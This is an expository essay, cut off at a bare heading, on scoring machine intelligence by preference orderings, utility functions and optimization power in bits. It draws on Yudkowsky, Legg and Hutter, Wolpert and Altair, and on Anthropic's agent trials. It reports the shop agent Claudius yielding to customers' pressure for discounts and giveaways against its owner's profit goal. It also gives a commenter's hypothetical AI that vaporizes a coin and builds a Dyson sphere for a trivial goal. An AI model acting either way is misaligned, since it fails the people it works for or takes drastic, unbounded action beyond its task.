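# Measuring Machine Intelligence by Preferences over Outcomes: Whose Ranking Counts?

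## Agents, outcomes and preference orderings

One way to measure an agent's intelligence is to rank the outcomes it could bring about from best to worst and see how far up the ranking it gets. The approach suits artificial systems because it requires no theory of how a system works inside. In principle, a person, an ant colony and a chess program can all be scored this way. But somebody has to supply the ranking, and two people who rank the outcomes differently can reach opposite conclusions about an agent's intelligence from the same behavior.

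A small commercial trial shows how easily this happens. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025, in which copies of its language model Claude did all the buying and selling. Anthropic ran several versions of the market in parallel. In one, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, sold an employee's folding bicycle for $65. In another, a copy of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

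The Opus agent's measured intelligence depends on whose preferences are used to rank the outcomes. Suppose that the seller and the buyer both cared only about money. The seller would rank the $65 sale first and the buyer would rank it last. A third person, who just wanted the bicycle to find a new owner, would rank the two sales equally. The Opus agent therefore beat the Haiku agent by the seller's ranking, lost to it by the buyer's and tied with it by the third person's.

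Anthropic wrote that people represented by "smarter" models got "objectively better outcomes". As sellers, Opus agents got $2.68 more on average for the same item than Haiku agents did; as buyers, they paid $2.45 less. Calling both results "better" depends on Anthropic's choice to score each agent by the interests of the person it represented. An evaluator who applied the sellers' preference for higher prices to every agent would conclude that Opus was good at selling and bad at buying.

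### Agents, environments and outcomes

An agent, here, is anything whose behavior someone is scoring. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe it as a physical entity that people wish to view in terms of its perceptions and actions, whether or not it thinks. Formally, an agent is a policy, a rule that turns a history of observations into actions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, allow the rule to be random, so that it gives a probability for each possible action. They put no limit on what carries out the rule, which could be a learning program, an algorithm that prints the digits of √e, or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

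The environment is the process that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and, in many formal treatments, a reward, which is a number marking how good the agent's current situation is. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and no heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses 1 earns 50 cents a round on average and a player who always guesses 0 earns 25. Whoever supplies the coins would presumably rank these two policies the other way round. Legg and Hutter count the player's winnings as success because they wrote the payout into the environment as the reward.

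An outcome is a final state of affairs. The evaluator (whoever chooses the ranking and the other inputs to the score) also decides how detailed its description should be. A description of the bicycle sale might include only the price, or also everything else the seller bought and sold that week. Anthropic tried something close to the broader description when it asked participants to rank their whole bundles of deals from the different versions of the market. Twenty-eight of them had an Opus agent in one of the two mixed versions and a Haiku agent in the other. Seventeen preferred the bundle Opus negotiated and eleven preferred Haiku's, even though Opus got better prices on average.

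How much credit an agent deserves for an outcome also depends on what would have happened without it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) represents this with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The Opus agent contributed little if a buyer with $65 would have turned up anyway, but a lot if the bicycle would almost certainly have stayed in the closet. Optimization power, a score in bits, is calculated using these default probabilities.

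### Preference orderings and utility functions

A preference ordering is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard account, which places two conditions on the relation "at least as good as". Completeness requires that for any outcomes A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A (if both are true, A and B tie). Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. When both conditions hold, any finite set of outcomes can be ranked in a single list, with ties allowed.

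Philosophers have doubts about both completeness and transitivity. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. A shopper's preferences might also fail to be transitive if different features stand out in different comparisons. The shopper might prefer car B to car A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its looks. Larry Temkin, among others, sees no reason why transitivity must hold in such cases, while John Broome holds that it is part of what "better" means. The money pump is a practical objection to such loops. A shopper who owns A will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little extra to get A back, ending up with the original car and less money.

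If a preference ranking contains a loop or leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared, there may be no definite answer to how far up the ranking an agent got. Most measures that score agents this way therefore assume that the ranking has no loops and covers every pair of outcomes.

An ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. An evaluator can assign higher numbers to better outcomes, but averages of those numbers are meaningless. For example, suppose one gamble has even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

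A utility function adds distances between outcomes to a preference ordering. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to recover these distances from a person's preferences between gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer the traveler a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveler has no preference. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both sets of numbers express the same preferences, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales.

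The distances between outcomes matter when an agent's results are uncertain. One selling agent might always get $38 for a bicycle, while another gets $65 half the time and otherwise fails to sell it. The seller ranks $65 above $38 and $38 above no sale, but that ranking alone does not determine which agent is better. On a utility scale where no sale is 0 and the $65 sale is 1, a seller who places $38 at 0.75 should favor the first agent, whose expected utility is 0.75 against 0.5 for the second. A seller who badly needs the larger sum and places $38 at 0.3 should favor the second agent.

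### Intelligence as achieving goals

Legg and Hutter drew on psychology to argue that success at reaching preferred outcomes can be called "intelligence". They gathered ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of judgment and adapting to circumstances. David Wechsler, who developed another widely used test, wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. In all ten definitions, an individual interacts with something outside itself. The definitions also involve succeeding or profiting in some way, which requires a goal, and their emphasis on learning implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide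 range of environments."

The closing words of that sentence exclude a policy that happens to fit one situation. In the coin game, always guessing 1 is the best policy when the coins are fair. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, that policy wins 18 percent of rounds, while always guessing 2 wins 81 percent. A player who counts the heads and adjusts will do well in both versions.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not mention reasoning, planning or memory. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, which a machine might achieve using capacities that humans lack. They grant that an agent without a goal could be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would then be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

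Luke Muehlhauser adopted the same definition in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He liked that it refers to performance, which outsiders can measure, and not to consciousness or any particular mechanism. Performance is also what people usually want to know about, for instance when they ask whether a machine could replace a human worker. And the definition allows comparisons between very different kinds of agent. But if two agents do equally well by their preferences and one uses far fewer resources, that one seems more intelligent, so Muehlhauser suggested dividing achievement by resources used.

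This is a leading view of intelligence, but not a settled one. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six kinds of definition, based on IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, efficiency of learning, and prediction, and observes that none is widely accepted. Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. The second part reintroduces goals, because a benefit has to be judged by some standard.

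### Whose ordering counts?

Legg and Hutter's sentence does not specify whose goals an agent has to achieve. Researchers have used the agent's own preferences, an ordering supplied from outside, and a combination of many orderings. These three approaches can lead to different judgments of *Project Vend*, a second trial by Anthropic. A copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. The agent was instructed to generate profits, but the shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, handed out discount codes to customers who pressed for them, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave one tungsten cube away.

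**The agent's own ordering.** Robert Sternberg, one of the psychologists on Legg and Hutter's list, defined intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain", noting that some people want good grades while others want to be good at basketball. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, applied the idea to machines by using the preference ordering of the agent under study. Muehlhauser likewise wrote of an agent's power to optimize the world "according to its preferences". To score Claudius this way, an evaluator must first find out what Claudius preferred. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests. If that willingness amounts to a preference for pleased customers over profit, the month went better by Claudius's ordering than the accounts suggest. But it is far from clear that it does. *Goal-Directedness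 is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) points out that inferring goals from behavior depends on the observer's prior assumptions about goals and agents, and that looking for goals inside a model depends on how one interprets its internal states.

**An ordering from outside.** Russell and Subramanian gave a clear early statement of this position, in a paper about rational behavior under limited computing power. They define a utility function U that assigns a number to each possible history of the environment's states, and they write that it "should be seen as external to the agent and its environment". The designer's task is to build an agent that scores well by U. The value of an agent f in an environment E is then

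V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E)),

where effects(f, E) is the history that results when f operates in E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, its value is the average of V over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. Some agents contain an explicit representation of U, but Russell and Subramanian do not require it. Their example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and routes each letter to a bin, with the aim of sorting accurately while rejecting few letters and avoiding jams. The machine need not want any of this. A post office that dreads misdirected mail and one that dreads backlogs could attach different utilities to the same day's sorting, and so rate the same machine differently.

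An outside ordering can apply even to things that no one would credit with wishes. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from the wiki of the research group Dovetail, gives the limiting case of a ball rolling down a hill. The ball moves steadily up an ordering in which lower positions are better, without any experience of liking it. Legg and Hutter's formal framework also takes the goal from outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian keep the utility function separate from the environment and call the pair a "task environment", whereas Legg and Hutter make the reward one of the environment's outputs, so whoever specifies the environment also specifies the goal. For Claudius, the outside ordering was the owner's, which ranked more profit above less, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

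An agent's outcomes can also be judged by a combination of many preference orderings. These may belong to the people the agent affects, who can disagree. If an agent gives away a shop's tungsten cube, the shop's owner would rank that outcome near the bottom, while the customer who took the cube home would rank it near the top. The orderings may instead be goals that an agent could have. Muehlhauser suggested in a footnote that a more precise definition of intelligence could average an agent's performance over a standard distribution of possible preferences and environments, with more weight on those relevant to human concerns, so that doing science counts for more than painting abstract art. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's formal measure, also averages performance, in its case over all computable environments and the rewards that come with them.

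Any such combination needs weights, and real stakeholders' utility numbers also can't be compared directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both rank Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam and are both indifferent between Bangkok and the same lottery. Their utility functions can be identical even if the cities range from a living hell to a dream come true for one person and only from bad to quite bad for the other. Nothing in their choices reveals the difference. An evaluator therefore has to decide how large one person's unit of utility is relative to another's before adding the shop owner's utility to the customers'.

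## Scoring an agent in bits against one ordering

Once an evaluator has chosen a preference ordering, a simple way to score an agent is by how likely an outcome at least as good would have been without it. Yudkowsky (2008) introduced such a score in *Optimization*, using a Toyota Corolla as an example. Almost any other arrangement of the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a worse vehicle or no vehicle at all. The Corolla isn't optimal, since a few arrangements would be faster or safer, but its designers still had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that are at least as good as the Corolla. Yudkowsky's score, optimization power, measures how small that fraction is.

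### From an outcome to a number of bits

To calculate the score, the evaluator takes the outcome that the agent produced and finds every outcome that ranks at least as high. The default probabilities of those outcomes add up to the chance of a result this good without the agent. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that chance:

OP(x) = log₂(1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x)),

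where x is the outcome and P is the default distribution, which the evaluator has to supply. Yudkowsky simply counted outcomes when there were finitely many, which amounts to treating them all as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses default probabilities instead of a count.

Suppose an agent sells a bicycle for $65, and the seller had a one-in-eight chance of getting at least that much anyway. The agent scores 3 bits by the seller's ordering. If the chance was one in 64, it scores 6. Each extra bit halves the chance, so a one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits. Because the score is logarithmic, it stays manageable for the many results that are far less likely than that. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take many more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce.

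The stakes don't affect an agent's score in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely by default, an agent that sets the switch to "saved" scores one bit, the same as an agent that makes a coin land heads.

Yudkowsky also treats the score as a measure of surprise. A 30-bit result would be very surprising if nothing were steering events, so he takes it as strong evidence that something was. A commenter on the post pointed out an exception. If we know that any optimizer at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without one.

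When an agent's results vary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the scores of the possible outcomes according to how likely the agent is to produce each one:

OP(agent) = Σ p(x | agent) × OP(x).

With eight equally likely outcomes, the best is worth 3 bits and the worst is worth 0. An agent that produces the best half the time and the worst half the time scores 1.5 bits on average. An agent that has no effect leaves all eight outcomes equally likely and averages about 1.09 bits, so a score slightly above zero is not evidence of skill.

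This average requires only an ordering. For uncertain results, Yudkowsky suggests measuring the fraction of all possible plans that have at least as much expected utility as the agent's plan, which requires a utility function. The evaluator then has to estimate what each plan would lead to, and may underrate an agent that understands the world better than the evaluator does. According to Yudkowsky, the main sign of this would be that the agent's plans keep turning out better than the evaluator expected.

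### The same two agents under different orderings

Suppose again that there are eight equally likely outcomes. Agent P always produces one of them and agent Q always produces another. The outcome in k-th place is worth log₂(8/k) bits, because k outcomes, including that one, are at least as good. Three evaluators watch P and Q, and each ranks the outcomes differently. The last row of the table reverses evaluator 1's ordering.

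| Ordering | Place of P's outcome | P's score (bits) | Place of Q's outcome | Q's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 1st | 3 | 8th | 0 |
| Evaluator 2 | 4th | 1 | 3rd | 1.42 |
| Evaluator 3 | 6th | 0.42 | 5th | 0.68 |
| Evaluator 1, reversed | 8th | 0 | 1st | 3 |

The evaluators all judge the same behavior from P and the same behavior from Q. Evaluator 1 concludes that P did as well as any agent could and that Q achieved nothing. Evaluators 2 and 3 both put Q slightly ahead. Someone who wants the exact opposite of what evaluator 1 wants would give Q full marks and P none.

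The evaluators also disagree about whether the agents beat the 1.09 bits scored by an agent that makes no difference. Q does and P doesn't under evaluator 2's ordering, while both score below that under evaluator 3's.

The same reversal is possible with any number of outcomes, as long as the two agents reliably produce different ones. Some ordering ranks P's outcome first and Q's last, and the opposite ordering swaps them. An evaluator who can choose any ordering can therefore give either agent the higher score.

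### Wolpert's percentile score

David Wolpert, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, arrived at a similar score from game theory. In *A Predictive Theory of Games* (2005), he wanted to predict the behavior of players who may not be fully rational, so he needed a way to measure how smart a player is. He had already used the score in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), where he called it "intelligence".

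The score holds everyone else's moves fixed and asks what fraction of a player's possible moves would have done no better than the one it made:

intelligence(a) = P(U(a′) ≤ U(a)),

where a is the player's move, a′ is a random choice from the possible moves, and U is a utility function. The best available move scores 1. If every player scores 1 by its own utility function, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own move. An evaluator can also restrict the comparison to the moves that a player actively considers, in which case a player can score 1 by choosing well from a short list.

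*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (2003) explains that the score depends only on the ranking of the moves, so an ordering is enough to calculate it. Suppose P and Q each had eight possible moves, one leading to each outcome. Evaluator 1 would score P at 1 and Q at 1/8, while evaluator 2 would score P at 5/8 and Q at 6/8. Which agent scores higher depends on the evaluator, as it does when the scores are in bits.

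The scales differ most near the top. Out of a million moves, the best scores 1 and the thousandth best scores 0.999. Measured in bits, they score about 20 and 10.

Wolpert's score also separates a player's choices from its circumstances. A chess player who finds the best available move in a hopeless position scores 1 for that move. Applying optimization power to the result of the game would give the same player 0 bits for losing.

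A single move can have several of Wolpert's scores, because U need not be the agent's own utility function. The 2003 paper gives each agent in a group a private utility function and gives the group a separate one. A move that ranks highest by an agent's own function may rank near the bottom by the group's.

### Power without intelligence

Yudkowsky proposed optimization power as a way to quantify the power of a mind, but an agent can achieve an unlikely result for reasons that have little to do with its mind. Suppose an unintelligent man finds the password to a bank's payment system and sends himself a million dollars. If his chance of becoming that rich by default was one in a billion, he scores about 30 bits, while a brilliant burglar who tries all day to get past the login screen and fails scores almost none.

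The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, pointing out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) later argued similarly, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, had little power and died in poverty.

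The same difficulty arises for machines. A commenter on *Optimization* described two identical computers with identical software, both locked underground on the Moon. Only one has enough energy within reach to get out. Their effects on the future could be vastly different, even though they think the same way. The commenter asked whether the energy should count as part of the agent.

Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing optimization power, the ability to shape the world, from intelligence, which is how efficiently an agent uses resources such as time, computing power, senses and limbs to shape it. Someone who loses their arms and legs becomes less powerful, but if they can still shape the world as they wish, they must be very intelligent.

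A score that ignores resources also overrates exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. A program that opens a bicycle lock by trying all 10,000 combinations scores 13.3 bits, the same as a locksmith who feels out the right digits in half a minute.

In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a defender of the score replied that time limits already count indirectly. An AI that will be smashed in a year unless it produces something achieves nothing, and scores zero, if its exhaustive search would take longer than that. A critic answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then get different scores, so the score isn't well defined until somebody sets the limits. The defender accepted that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm. That makes the score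 well defined, but a faster computer can then raise it without any improvement in the program.

### Small targets that are easy to hit

Another objection is that an outcome can be extremely unlikely by default and still be easy to produce. A reader whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby gave an example in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts. The task is to write a string of ten million zeros and ones in which no two neighboring digits differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones. Either one scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can write it. If the task is instead to write ten million digits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file, far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task is much harder.

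Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author, had pointed out under *Optimization* that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with finding true-or-false values that satisfy a complicated logical formula. If the two problems are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, their solutions score the same number of bits, even though a pocket calculator can subtract and no fast general method is known for the formulas.

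Yudkowsky replied that Toby's string seems easy because a short program for writing it comes to mind immediately. An agent that could only submit random strings to a judge and hear whether each was right or wrong would find the song easier. Another commenter objected that the string would be easier again if the judge gave graded feedback. How hard a target is to hit therefore depends on the agent's method and the feedback it gets, and the formula includes neither.

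An evaluator could instead choose a default distribution in which obvious answers are likely. If the two uniform strings had a combined default probability of 1/4, writing either one would earn only 2 bits. But Yudkowsky warned that evaluators who do this bring their own intelligence into the problem, since what is obvious to a human may not be obvious to a machine.

Yudkowsky preferred to keep difficulty and optimization power separate. After building the chess computer Deep Blue, its programmers could win another game by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to find winning moves in every game. So he would compare the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue and not with the programmers.

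Legg still objected that if the score quantifies the power of a mind, something with a very high score should be a powerful mind, yet very simple programs can get enormous scores. His objection shows that bits alone don't measure intelligence, but the score can still measure how unlikely a result was. In *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 discussion, one critic of the formula still considered optimization power a good informal concept, and a better one than "intelligence", provided that nobody takes it too literally.

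### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky also distinguished intelligence from bits of optimization power, defining it in *Measuring Optimization Power* as "efficient cross-domain optimization". To account for efficiency, he suggested dividing an agent's optimization power by the resources it used. He called evolution stupid by human standards, even though humans can't yet build a butterfly, because it needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms. The cross-domain requirement separates human intelligence from a beaver's skill at building dams or a chess program's skill at chess.

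The definition deals with several of the objections. The locksmith uses less time than exhaustive search, so he scores higher. The village idiot's success depends on one password and won't carry over to other problems. Stalin got his way in many domains, but he used the labor of millions of people, which an evaluator could count as a resource.

Hanson objected that dividing bits by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that it was "handwaving". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second mind is probably much better designed. If each blind guess takes one operation, a trillion guesses will typically find a 40-bit result, so the first mind does no better than chance. The second does far better, because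 guessing would take about 10²⁴ operations to find an 80-bit result.

There is also no obvious way to add up different resources, such as memory and processing time. Hanson proposed borrowing the production function from economics, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs and shows how much an extra unit of each input would add. Yudkowsky answered that someone still has to value the inputs and outputs, and that using market prices leaves this to investors, who may do it badly. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs of agents would then be unranked.

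The definition doesn't specify the domains either. Toby remarked that they presumably can't include every possible problem. He was alluding to *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), which proved that an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems does worse on another. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every search algorithm does equally well, so a cross-domain score can favor one of them only if somebody decides that certain problems matter more.

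After settling the resources and domains, the evaluator still needs an ordering of the outcomes in each domain. If P and Q use the same resources, dividing their scores by resources used leaves P ahead under evaluator 1's ordering and Q ahead under evaluator 2's, which is the reverse. If this happens in a hundred domains, the two evaluators will disagree in every one.

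## The evaluator's other choices: default, description and strength of preference

Two evaluators who rank every outcome in the same order can still give an agent different scores. To score it in bits, they also have to decide how likely each outcome would have been without the agent, what counts as a single outcome, and when to observe the outcome. If the agent's results are uncertain, they have to decide how much better one outcome is than another.

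### The default distribution

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If a person in Berkeley had an even chance of ending up with a taco anyway, getting one scores 1 bit. If the chance in the desert was one in a million, getting one there scores about 20 bits. But the commenter doubted that using these probabilities solves much. Working out how unlikely a taco is in the desert is close to working out how hard it is to get one there, which is what the score was supposed to measure.

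The default can also depend on the evaluator's own abilities. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky observes that people give little credit for solutions that look obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would struggle to find them. Suppose random guessing matches or beats a particular answer one time in 1,000, while a typical person does so nine times in ten. The answer scores about 10 bits against random guessing and 0.15 bits against the person. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. Programs looked stupid because their answers, though far better than chance, were still worse than the ones people found obvious.

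Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers expect it to win, so under their default it gets almost no credit for another win. An evaluator whose default is random legal moves gives Deep Blue full credit for every win, so if each win is worth 50 bits, a hundred wins are worth 5,000.

It isn't always clear what "without the agent" means. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Alex Altair (2012) asked whether the agent's matter should be gone, the matter should be present but inactive, or the agent should never have existed. These alternatives are easier to imagine for an AI in a box than for evolution or a forest fire.

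One commenter suggested replacing the agent's output with random noise. A paralyzed person would then not score lower for failing to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain could have raised it. Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. Random inputs make a car jerk around and hit things, whereas it sits still with nobody at the controls. Suppose two evaluators both rank an undamaged car above a damaged one, and a driver brings the car home undamaged. The evaluator who compares the driver with a parked car gives a score of 0 bits, because the parked car was certain to stay undamaged. The evaluator who compares the driver with random inputs gives about 10 bits, if those inputs would leave the car undamaged one time in 1,000.

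Even a simple goal can have several reasonable defaults. In Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a rocket carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. An evaluator who knows nothing about the rocket could treat every location in a region containing both planets as equally likely. One who knows how much energy the fuel will release could consider only outcomes in which it releases that amount. A third could consider only orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. If the chances of a safe return under these defaults are one in a trillion, one in a million and one in a thousand, the rocket scores about 40, 20 and 10 bits. Altair concluded that there isn't always an objective way to measure optimization, and that results become less surprising as the evaluator assumes more about the system.

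The evaluator's knowledge of the agent is especially hard to handle. Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will get there. Suppose the drive has ten intersections with three choices at each, and only one route reaches the airport in time. A driver who turned at random would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of taking that route, so arriving on time scores 15.8 bits. But Yudkowsky doesn't think his friend is turning at random, and if he is 99 percent sure that they will arrive on time, arriving scores only about 0.01 bits by his own beliefs.

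Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the evaluator therefore has to forget that the friend is an agent while still believing everything else about the city and the car. This is often easy in a particular case, but Demski suspected that any general procedure would need a way to detect agents in order to determine what to forget. The evaluator could then use the score to check agents already found, but not to find them.

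### Is the score about the world or the observer?

Garrett Baker, another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected more broadly that if the score measures surprise, then learning how an agent works should make its results count as less optimized, and nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. The commenter who gave the taco example agreed that something was wrong, because probabilities describe an observer's beliefs about the world, while optimization seems to be a feature of the world itself.

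Altair replied that the score measures how surprising a result would be if there were no optimizer. Someone who knows about the optimizer won't be surprised by what it does, but can still work out how surprising the result would have been without it. Altair added that a system optimizes if its state moves up an ordering, which involves no probabilities, and that bits are one way to measure how much it optimizes. Dovetail uses similar definitions, in which only counting bits requires probabilities.

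The commenter was not convinced, because an object's length doesn't seem to depend on anyone's beliefs the way a number of bits does. Altair hoped to find a more objective measure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. An ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whoever is looking. He was still working through the mathematics.

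Another reply used a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, tidying it is worth 11 bits. The bits measure the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, not uncertainty about the robot. An experiment can estimate this difference by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without. This replaces the observer's beliefs with measured frequencies, but the evaluator still has to choose what to compare the robot with. A room without the robot, a room with the robot switched off and a room in which the robot moves at random could all give different results.

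### Describing the outcomes

The evaluator's description of the outcomes affects the score most directly when the evaluator counts outcomes and treats them as equally likely. In an example from Altair's draft, a coin is flipped three times and more heads is better. An evaluator who lists the eight possible sequences gives three heads a score of 3 bits, because only one sequence in eight is that good. An evaluator who lists only the number of heads (0, 1, 2 or 3) and treats those four outcomes as equally likely gives three heads a score of only 2 bits.

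The discrepancy disappears when the probabilities are known. Three fair coins all land heads one time in eight, however anyone groups the outcomes. But there is often no obvious probability to use. Suppose an agent has to print a whole number, smaller numbers are better, and it prints 0. If the printer can print up to ten digits and every number is equally likely, the agent scores 33 bits. With up to twenty digits, it scores 66, though the task is no harder.

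A description can also keep a score very low. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, to power an endless search for signs that someone tricked it and the coin still exists. Yet it scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin already had a slightly better than even chance of not landing heads (it could have landed on its edge, for instance).

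No agent can score more than this for that goal. The maximum depends only on the default probability of the outcomes tied for first place, which is just over a half here. A more detailed description that mentions the missing coin and the captured star doesn't change the maximum if the evaluator still regards every way of not landing heads as equally good.

The score can change if the evaluator extends the description in time. Suppose an outcome covers the next hundred flips, and the evaluator prefers fewer heads to more. Vaporizing the coin prevents heads on all of them, so it scores about 100 bits.

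### Choosing when to look

The evaluator also has to choose when to judge the results. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), also by Altair, describes three paths that a system might take up an ordering. One system improves throughout. Another gets worse at first, as if it were investing, and then overtakes the first. A third seems to achieve little until it suddenly improves a lot. The table gives made-up scores in bits for three agents like these.

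| Scored after | Steady agent | Investing agent | Late agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 months | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 months | 8 | 10 | 15 |

Each agent comes first at one of the three dates, so evaluators with the same ordering and default can disagree about which agent is best.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a post from the research program AI Safety Camp, considers whether an evaluator could score the whole path instead. With only an ordering, the evaluator can't average the states along the path but can pick the best, worst or median state. Judging by the best state favors an agent that reaches a very good state even once, while judging by the worst favors an agent that avoids bad states throughout. The evaluator could also require every state to be at least as good as the one before, but this would rule out the investing agent.

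In a comment quoted in the post, Altair said that he never combines states along a path, because once we know how good the later states are, it no longer matters how good the earlier ones were. The evaluator still has to decide how late to look.

### How much better is better?

Optimization power uses only an ordering of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* described a problem in which half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

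Altair made a related point about missed opportunities. Suppose two agents each reach an outcome worth 10, and each had a one-in-eight chance of doing at least that well by default. Both score 3 bits. But if the best available outcome was worth 11 for one agent and a million for the other, the second agent missed far more.

When results are uncertain, ignoring these differences can change which agent ranks higher. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel gave an example with three equally likely outcomes, whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. One action always leads to the middle outcome, and another is equally likely to lead to the worst or the best. The table compares both actions with the default and adds a second evaluator, who ranks the outcomes in the same order but assigns them utilities of 0, 1 and 4.

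| Action | Average bits | Expected utility (0, 3, 4) | Expected utility (0, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 0.58 | 3 | 1 |
| Even chance of worst or best | 0.79 | 2 | 2 |
| Default | 0.72 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

The gamble scores more bits than either the certain outcome or the default of doing nothing. The first evaluator should still prefer the certain outcome to the gamble, because its expected utility is higher, and should even prefer doing nothing to the gamble. The second evaluator should prefer the gamble to both alternatives.

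Averaging the bits leads to the same choice as the second evaluator's because it amounts to assuming a particular utility function. The three outcomes are worth 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so the middle one is 37 percent of the way from worst to best. The second evaluator puts it at 25 percent and the first at 75 percent. Anyone who puts it below 50 percent should prefer the gamble, as the second evaluator does. The 37 percent depends only on the default distribution, so changing the default probabilities would change it even if nobody's preferences changed.

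### Adding utilities to the score

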